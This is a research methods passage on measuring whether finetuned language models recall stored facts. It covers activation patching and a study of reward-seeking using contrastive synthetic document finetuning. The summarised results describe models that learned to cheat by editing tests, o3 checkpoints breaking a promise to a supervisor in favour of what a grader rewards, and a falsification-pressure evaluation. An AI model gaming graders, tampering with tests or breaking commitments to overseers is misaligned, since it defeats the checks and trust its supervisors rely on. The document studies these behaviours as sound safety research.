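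Measuring these contributions is possible because a model computes token scores from a sum. Each component adds a vector to the hidden state, and the model compares the final state with a fixed vector for each token. If $o_j$ is the vector added by component $j$ at the last position (after the model's final rescaling), and $u_G$ and $u_F$ are the fixed vectors for the first German and first French word, then

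$$L=\sum_j (u_G-u_F)\cdot o_j$$

Here $L$ compares only those two words, such as "Es" and "Il". Subtracting the original model's contributions from the finetuned model's gives $\Delta_j$, the part of finetuning's effect that comes through component $j$. The persistence ratio then becomes

$$\text{persistence ratio}=\frac{\sum_j\Delta_j^{\text{contradicted}}}{\sum_j\Delta_j^{\text{neutral}}}$$

This can show what lies behind an intermediate ratio. Suppose that finetuning adds 4.5 nats under the neutral prompt, 3.5 through attention heads that read the name Pangolin and 1 through the last few layers. Under the French prompt, the heads contribute 0.1 and the last layers still contribute 1. The ratio is 1.1/4.5, or 0.24. One part of the effect has almost vanished and the other hasn't changed, which suggests a displaced memory alongside a small habit. If both parts had shrunk to a quarter, the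 ratio would have been about the same, but a general weakening would be a better explanation. (These numbers are invented.)

The method counts only what a component adds directly to the final state. If a head in an early layer retrieves the fact and passes it to later layers, the method might attribute its contribution to them. A habit tied to the name could also act through heads that attend to "Pangolin". To find out whether the German replies depend on the stored fact, the experimenter has to change the activations and measure the effect on the replies.

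### Replacing activations alongside the contradicting prompt

Activation replacement, also called activation patching, means copying a hidden state from one run of a model into another and continuing the computation. One could copy the state before the reply from the neutral run into the run with the French sentence and check whether the model replies in German again, but the outcome would be hard to interpret, and Jang's result with other countries' capitals shows why. The copied state might contain the German fact, or it might only make recall possible again. A state copied from late in the computation would also contain the nearly finished choice of language.

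Removing the fact is more informative. The design proposed here needs the finetuned model and the comparison model, which is trained on the same Pangolin documents without the statements about language. Both started from the same original, so their states should be similar enough to exchange. The experimenter can check this by exchanging states on unrelated prompts, which should hardly change the output.

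1. Ask both models which language Pangolin replies in. Copy the comparison model's state into the finetuned model at one token and layer at a time, and find a place where this stops the answer "German". The last token of the name is a good candidate, because it also appears in the weather question.
2. Average the difference between the two models' states at that place over many wordings of the question. This gives a direction that approximates the stored fact. Check that removing the direction, without replacing the rest of the state, also stops the answer "German".
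3. Remove the same direction while the finetuned model answers the weather question, once with the neutral prompt and once with the French sentence before the question. Measure how far $L$ falls each time.

The experimenter should choose the place and direction using only the direct questions, before looking at any weather replies. The results can then be used to distinguish between explanations that the persistence ratio can confuse.

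| Explanation | Persistence ratio | Fall in $L$ under the neutral prompt | Fall in $L$ under the French prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recalled fact, replaced by the prompt | Near 0 | Large | Small |
| Recalled fact that adds to the prompt's effect | Near 1 | Large | Large |
| Habit that adds to the prompt's effect | Near 1 | Small | Small |
| Habit that the prompt suppresses | Near 0 | Small | Small |

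In the invented case B, the finetuned model's $L$ is 4.5 under the neutral prompt and 0 under the French one, and the ratio of 1 suggests a habit. If removing the direction lowers these values to 0.5 and −4, the German replies depended on the recalled fact under both prompts, despite the ratio. If the values stay at 4.5 and 0, a habit is the better explanation.

As a control, the experimenter should remove a random direction of the same size and confirm that this has little effect. They should also check that the finetuned model can still follow "Reply in German." after the tested direction is removed. If it can't, the removal has damaged its ability to write German, and the fall in $L$ is not evidence about recall.

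The hardest check is to remove the direction from the matched demonstration model too. If that also stops its German replies, the direction at least partly encodes the habit of replying in German. This could easily happen if the model uses some of the same activations to represent German as a topic and to write in it.

A negative result is weaker evidence than a positive one, because the model may store the fact in more than one place and later layers can sometimes compensate for a removal. The direction found with direct questions might also miss a version of the fact that the model uses only in conversation. Slocum's model, for example, applied a false law of gravity in one kind of task and rejected it in another. Jang and colleagues set a useful standard for their own interventions, under which they would report an intervention as uninterpretable, rather than as showing no effect, if it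 changed recall with the ordinary sentence by more than 0.05 in any training run. For Pangolin, a similar standard would limit how much the removal may change replies unrelated to language.

When the behaviour depends on two facts, the same procedure can help to show whether the model has stored the conclusion that follows from them. The experimenter finds the direction for Pangolin's language with questions about Pangolin, then removes it while asking Latent's assistant about the weather. The removal has to cover every token, because the name Pangolin doesn't appear in the question. German replies should become less likely if the model works from the premise, but should continue if it has stored a separate conclusion about Latent's assistant, unless the premise and the conclusion share a direction. Asking which language Latent's assistant uses, with the direction removed, would help to detect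 that overlap.

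## Training two copies on opposite facts instead of contradicting one in the prompt

An alternative to contradicting a stored fact in the prompt is to train one copy of a model on the fact and another on its opposite, then give both the same prompt. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues at OpenAI and Apollo Research used this design in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026).

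Højmark and colleagues wanted to know whether reinforcement learning, with an automated grader scoring the outputs, produces "reward-seeking" models, which do whatever they believe the grader rewards. As long as the grader rewards what the developers intend, nobody can tell from a model's behaviour whether it is reward-seeking or has learned to do what they intend. They therefore measured how much a model's behaviour changes when its beliefs about the grader change.

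They had two reasons for not stating the grader's preferences in the prompt. The preferences were false and often implausible, so a model would probably disbelieve a prompt that stated them. A capable model might also recognise the statement as a test and do what it thinks the tester wants. When they tried stating the preferences to GPT-5.5, it wrote in its reasoning, "maybe this is trap to see if model chooses grading over OpenAI?" A model could be just as suspicious of a sentence about Pangolin's French, and its reply would then depend on what it thinks the experimenter is testing.

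### Belief transfer

Højmark and colleagues chose preferences about Python style that don't affect whether a program works. One concerned whether to build a list with a loop or a "list comprehension", which does the same job in a single expression. The others concerned quotation marks and error handling. The documents attributed each preference to one of four "authorities": the grader, the users of AI coding tools, OpenAI's leadership or EU law. EU law was a control, because it should have little effect on how a model writes code.

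At first they took models already trained to please a particular authority and trained each one further on documents about a single authority. They expected a model's style to change most when the documents described the preference of the authority it had been trained to please. But the models' style changed by about the same amount whichever authority the documents described.

The models' written reasoning showed why. One model, trained to please OpenAI's leadership, had learned from the documents that a fictional EU regulation required list comprehensions. It reasoned that the leadership would want to comply, so it wrote comprehensions. Højmark and colleagues call this belief transfer. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a summary for OpenAI's blog, they say that training may instead have made comprehensions more salient.

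### How contrastive SDF works

Their solution, contrastive synthetic document finetuning, gives two authorities opposite preferences.

1. Generate documents in which the grader prefers comprehensions and others in which the leadership prefers loops. Each set has 4,600 documents, or about 10 million tokens.
2. Finetune one copy of the model on both sets together.
3. Finetune a second copy on documents with the preferences swapped, so that the grader prefers loops and the leadership prefers comprehensions.
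4. Give both copies the same programming tasks, without mentioning these preferences, and count how often each uses comprehensions.

Let $p$ be the rate of comprehensions in the copy that learned that the grader prefers them, and $q$ the rate in the copy that learned the reverse. Højmark and colleagues measure the difference between the two copies' log-odds:

$$\text{log-odds gap}=\log\frac{p}{1-p}-\log\frac{q}{1-q}$$

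A positive gap means the model sides with the grader. The researchers add one imaginary response of each kind to the counts to avoid infinite log-odds. With 300 responses and no comprehensions, the log-odds are therefore −5.7, even if the true rate is far lower than this implies.

Both copies learn about both authorities and both styles, and only the pairing differs. If training makes comprehensions more salient, it should do so in both copies, so the effect should largely cancel. Belief transfer is also less likely, because the documents state what the other authority wants. Anthropic used a similar comparison in an earlier experiment on reward hacking, which is the exploitation of flaws in how a model is scored. Its documents for and against reward hacking used related keywords about equally often, but one set had 149.9 million tokens and the other 92.3 million. Højmark and colleagues matched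 the lengths of their sets to within about 500 tokens.

The researchers left out the tag and the ordinary web text that Slocum's team had used to stop models from bringing up a fact where it didn't belong. They wanted models to recall the facts more easily, because in early trials models could state the preferences when asked but often failed to use them in programming tasks.

The documents were supposed to describe only what each authority rewards, never how a model behaves, so that the model would have nothing to imitate. The published samples don't fully achieve this. In one, a fictional executive claims that 94% of the code from OpenAI's models already follows the leadership's rule on quotation marks. Another, about the grader, includes several code examples that use comprehensions. Each copy trains on code in both styles, so a general habit of writing in one style should cancel out when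 the copies are compared, but a learned association between the grader and one style would remain. The model could pick up that association from the code examples without using the stated preference.

### Testing the measure on models with known training

To validate the method, Højmark and colleagues finetuned three copies of OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b: one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. They then applied contrastive SDF to each copy.

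On short Python tasks, every model followed the authority it had been trained to please. The same documents about the grader and the leadership led the model trained to please the grader to adopt the grader's style, and the model trained to please the leadership to adopt the leadership's. These opposite effects are hard to explain by an association between words in the documents and a style of code.

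The results were less clear on three other sets of coding tasks, where the model trained to please users sided slightly with the grader. Højmark and colleagues point out that gpt-oss-120b leaned towards the grader before training, and that training moved it towards users on all four sets. This explanation is reasonable, but it means we can't tell from the sign of a single gap whether a model was trained to please users or the grader. Comparing the gaps before and after training is more reliable.

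They made that comparison with two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained on coding tasks using reinforcement learning. Both had learned to cheat by editing the tests that checked their work. The average gap in the grader's favour on comprehensions was 33 percentage points for the original gpt-oss-120b and 86 for the version that had learned to cheat. For Kimi K2.5, the gap rose from 2 points to 15. The documents never mentioned editing tests, so the larger gaps suggest that both models had learned something broader than one way of cheating.

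### Results for o3

The main experiment used four checkpoints, or saved versions, from a reinforcement learning run for OpenAI's o3 that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. The researchers finetuned 36 copies of each checkpoint, one for each combination of six pairs of authorities, three styles and two directions.

The grader's average advantage over every other authority across 14 coding evaluations was larger at the last checkpoint than at the first. The estimated probability of an increase was 1.000 for all three pairings that included the grader. Pairings without the grader changed less, although the probability of an increase was 0.98 for users against EU law. On two of the four original evaluations, the increase was small or uncertain for some pairings.

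The researchers then tested a choice between honesty and finishing a task instead of coding style. The model had to promise a supervisor never to use a file-editing tool that it needed for its assignment. One copy had learned that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and the other had learned the reverse. The last column shows the log-odds gap calculated from the reported percentages.

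| Checkpoint | Broke the promise: grader rewards finishing the task | Broke the promise: grader rewards honesty | Gap in nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 0.75 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

The late checkpoint already broke the promise about 87% of the time before this finetuning, so almost all of its gap came from the copy that had learned that the grader rewards honesty. At the early checkpoint, both copies broke the promise much less often than before finetuning. Højmark and colleagues suspect that the documents had made honesty more salient in both. Taking the gap between the copies cancels out such an effect only if it is equally strong in both, so the starting rate is worth reporting too.

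Each percentage comes from one finetuned copy. When the researchers repeated a different experiment five times on a smaller model, the rates varied by 4 to 6 points, a range that probably understates the variation because the five training sets shared most of their documents. The 78-point gap at the late checkpoint is far too large to be noise, but the 16-point gap at the early checkpoint is less certain. A second honesty evaluation, in which the model was under pressure to falsify regulatory reports, also produced a large gap at the late checkpoint and a small one at the early one. But all this evidence comes from one training run of one family of models, mostly on short tasks.

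### Whether the models recalled the preferences

In some responses, the models clearly recalled what they had learned. One late o3 copy wrote out a passage, as if quoting a document, saying that the leadership treated any broken commitment as a failure. The passage was not in the prompt, so the model had retrieved it from its weights. The copy then reasoned that the grader would run the tests, and broke its promise.

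Such written recall was rare in many evaluations. The researchers divided responses to ten of the coding evaluations into five groups by reasoning length. Even in the group with the longest reasoning, only about 1% of responses at the early checkpoint and 11% at the late one mentioned any of the preferences from the documents.

The gap might therefore have grown only because the late checkpoint recalled the preferences more often. To check, Højmark and colleagues recalculated the gap using only responses that recalled a preference correctly. It still grew in the grader's favour, with a probability of at least 0.997 for each pairing. However, this filter kept at most 1.1% of the early checkpoint's responses on any of those ten evaluations, and the few early responses that mentioned the grader may have been unusual in other ways.

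The remaining responses, which never mention a preference, are more informative about whether a model looks a fact up, but the researchers don't report the gap for them separately. If the gap persisted in these responses, either the models were recalling the preference silently or training had changed their coding habits. If it disappeared, the overall gap would more likely come from the models recalling the preference in writing.

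One copy of the model trained to please the leadership had learned that EU law prefers comprehensions and the leadership prefers loops. When asked directly, it almost always gave the leadership's preference correctly, but gave EU law's correctly only 27% of the time. The researchers repeated the questions and read its reasoning. In 18% of its answers about EU law, it recalled both preferences but gave the leadership's, and in another 33% it swapped the two.

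A new copy trained only on the EU documents answered correctly every time. Højmark and colleagues conclude that the first copy had also learned the fact, but its tendency to please the leadership interfered with its answers. The new copy's answers show that the documents can teach the fact, but not that the first copy had learned it equally well. A Pangolin model could likewise know its language and still give a wrong answer about it, so it is worth reading the model's reasoning before concluding that the fact isn't stored.

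Low recall also makes a small gap hard to interpret. The researchers had to revise their documents and training method many times before they got reliable results. If they found no gap in a new model, they couldn't easily tell whether the model ignored graders or the documents hadn't influenced it.

### Stating the same preferences in the prompt

In an appendix, Højmark and colleagues tried the simpler method of stating the two authorities' preferences in the prompt and swapping them between conditions. These models hadn't been finetuned on the documents, so they had no stored facts about these preferences for the prompt to contradict. The experiment shows how well a prompt can replace finetuning as a way of changing beliefs, but not whether a model follows the prompt or its finetuning when the two conflict.

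The method worked when an instruction told the model which authority to please. Without that instruction, both o3 checkpoints still sided with the grader, but the late one didn't do so consistently more than the early one. When the preferences were in the user's message, the grader's advantage over users rose from 56 points at the early checkpoint to 69 at the late one, while its advantage over the leadership barely changed, from 50 to 48. When the preferences were in the system or developer message, the grader's advantages were larger at the early checkpoint.

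GPT-5.5 was even more sensitive to the prompt. With the preferences in the user's message, it favoured the grader by 19 points in one pairing and 40 in the other. Adding a short label that hinted at a "subtle bug" made both gaps slightly negative.

The researchers think the prompt method failed mainly because the late checkpoint reasoned more about what the evaluation was testing. The evidence for this is indirect. The o3 checkpoints rarely recognised a test explicitly and then chose against the grader. The late checkpoint was also worse at following ordinary instructions, which would have reduced its gaps anyway. Their argument is also partly circular, because they judge the prompt method by whether it shows the increase that they expected and that contrastive SDF found. They acknowledge that the prompt results would also fit a model whose reward-seeking hadn't increased, but consider this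 less likely.

These results are a reason for the Pangolin experimenter to try the French sentence in several places and to read the model's reasoning for signs that it suspects a test. Contrastive SDF seems to avoid most of this suspicion. The researchers searched about 80,000 responses from the finetuned models and found only one in which a model considered that the information might be fake. They couldn't check for doubts that the models didn't write down.

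### A gap between copies does not show lookup

Contrastive SDF shows that changing the training documents changes the behaviour, but the two copies have different weights, which is consistent with all three explanations of Pangolin's German. Whenever a copy writes code, it might recall that the grader prefers comprehensions. It might instead have concluded during training that it should use comprehensions, and stored that conclusion. Or training might have tied a habit of writing comprehensions to the copy's internal representation of the grader. This habit would be strongest in a model that thinks about graders whenever it programs, which could explain why the same documents affected differently trained models differently.

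Written reasoning can produce the same pattern. The model trained to please the leadership often began its reasoning with the question of what the leadership would want. Once the word "leadership" was in the text, a habit tied to it could influence the code that followed, just as the name Pangolin in a prompt could trigger a reply in German.

Højmark and colleagues assume that their finetuning changed only the beliefs they targeted. The models with known training give some support for this, but they didn't compare the original and finetuned models broadly on unrelated tasks. Adding a contradicting prompt would help test the assumption.

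#### Combining the two designs

For Pangolin, the experimenter would train one copy on documents in which Pangolin replies in German and Ocelot in French, and a second copy on documents with the languages swapped. Both copies would then answer as Pangolin, first with a neutral prompt and then with a prompt containing the sentence "Pangolin replies in Italian." That sentence contradicts what both copies learned without mentioning German or French.

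As before, let $L$ be the log-odds of German over French. The share of the gap that survives is

$$\frac{L_{\text{copy 1, Italian}}-L_{\text{copy 2, Italian}}}{L_{\text{copy 1, neutral}}-L_{\text{copy 2, neutral}}}$$

As an invented example, suppose $L$ is 4.5 in the first copy and −4.5 in the second under the neutral prompt, a gap of 9. If the Italian sentence replaces a recalled fact in both copies, $L$ might move to 0.3 and −0.3, leaving 7% of the gap. If each copy instead has a habit whose effect adds to the prompt's, the gap should stay near 9. In either case, both copies might reply in Italian almost every time, so the experimenter would have to read the token probabilities of German and French replies.

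This comparison avoids the bias in the original persistence ratio when finetuning changes how a model responds to prompts in general. Both copies have had the same amount and kind of training, so they should respond about equally to the Italian sentence, and any shared change cancels out. Both are also equally familiar with Pangolin's name.

As in the original test, the gap could still be large if the model recalls a fact, and small if the Italian sentence suppresses a habit. To measure how much that sentence suppresses a known habit, the experimenter could train two more copies, one on German replies from Pangolin and one on French replies.

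The same approach would work for the o3 copies that learned opposite preferences about style. Both would receive a line stating that the grader for this task checks only whether the program works. If the gap in style disappeared, the copies were probably acting on what they believed about the grader at the time. The line might also make them suspect a test, so a control prompt should include an equally conspicuous fact about the grader that is unrelated to style, such as how quickly it returns a score.
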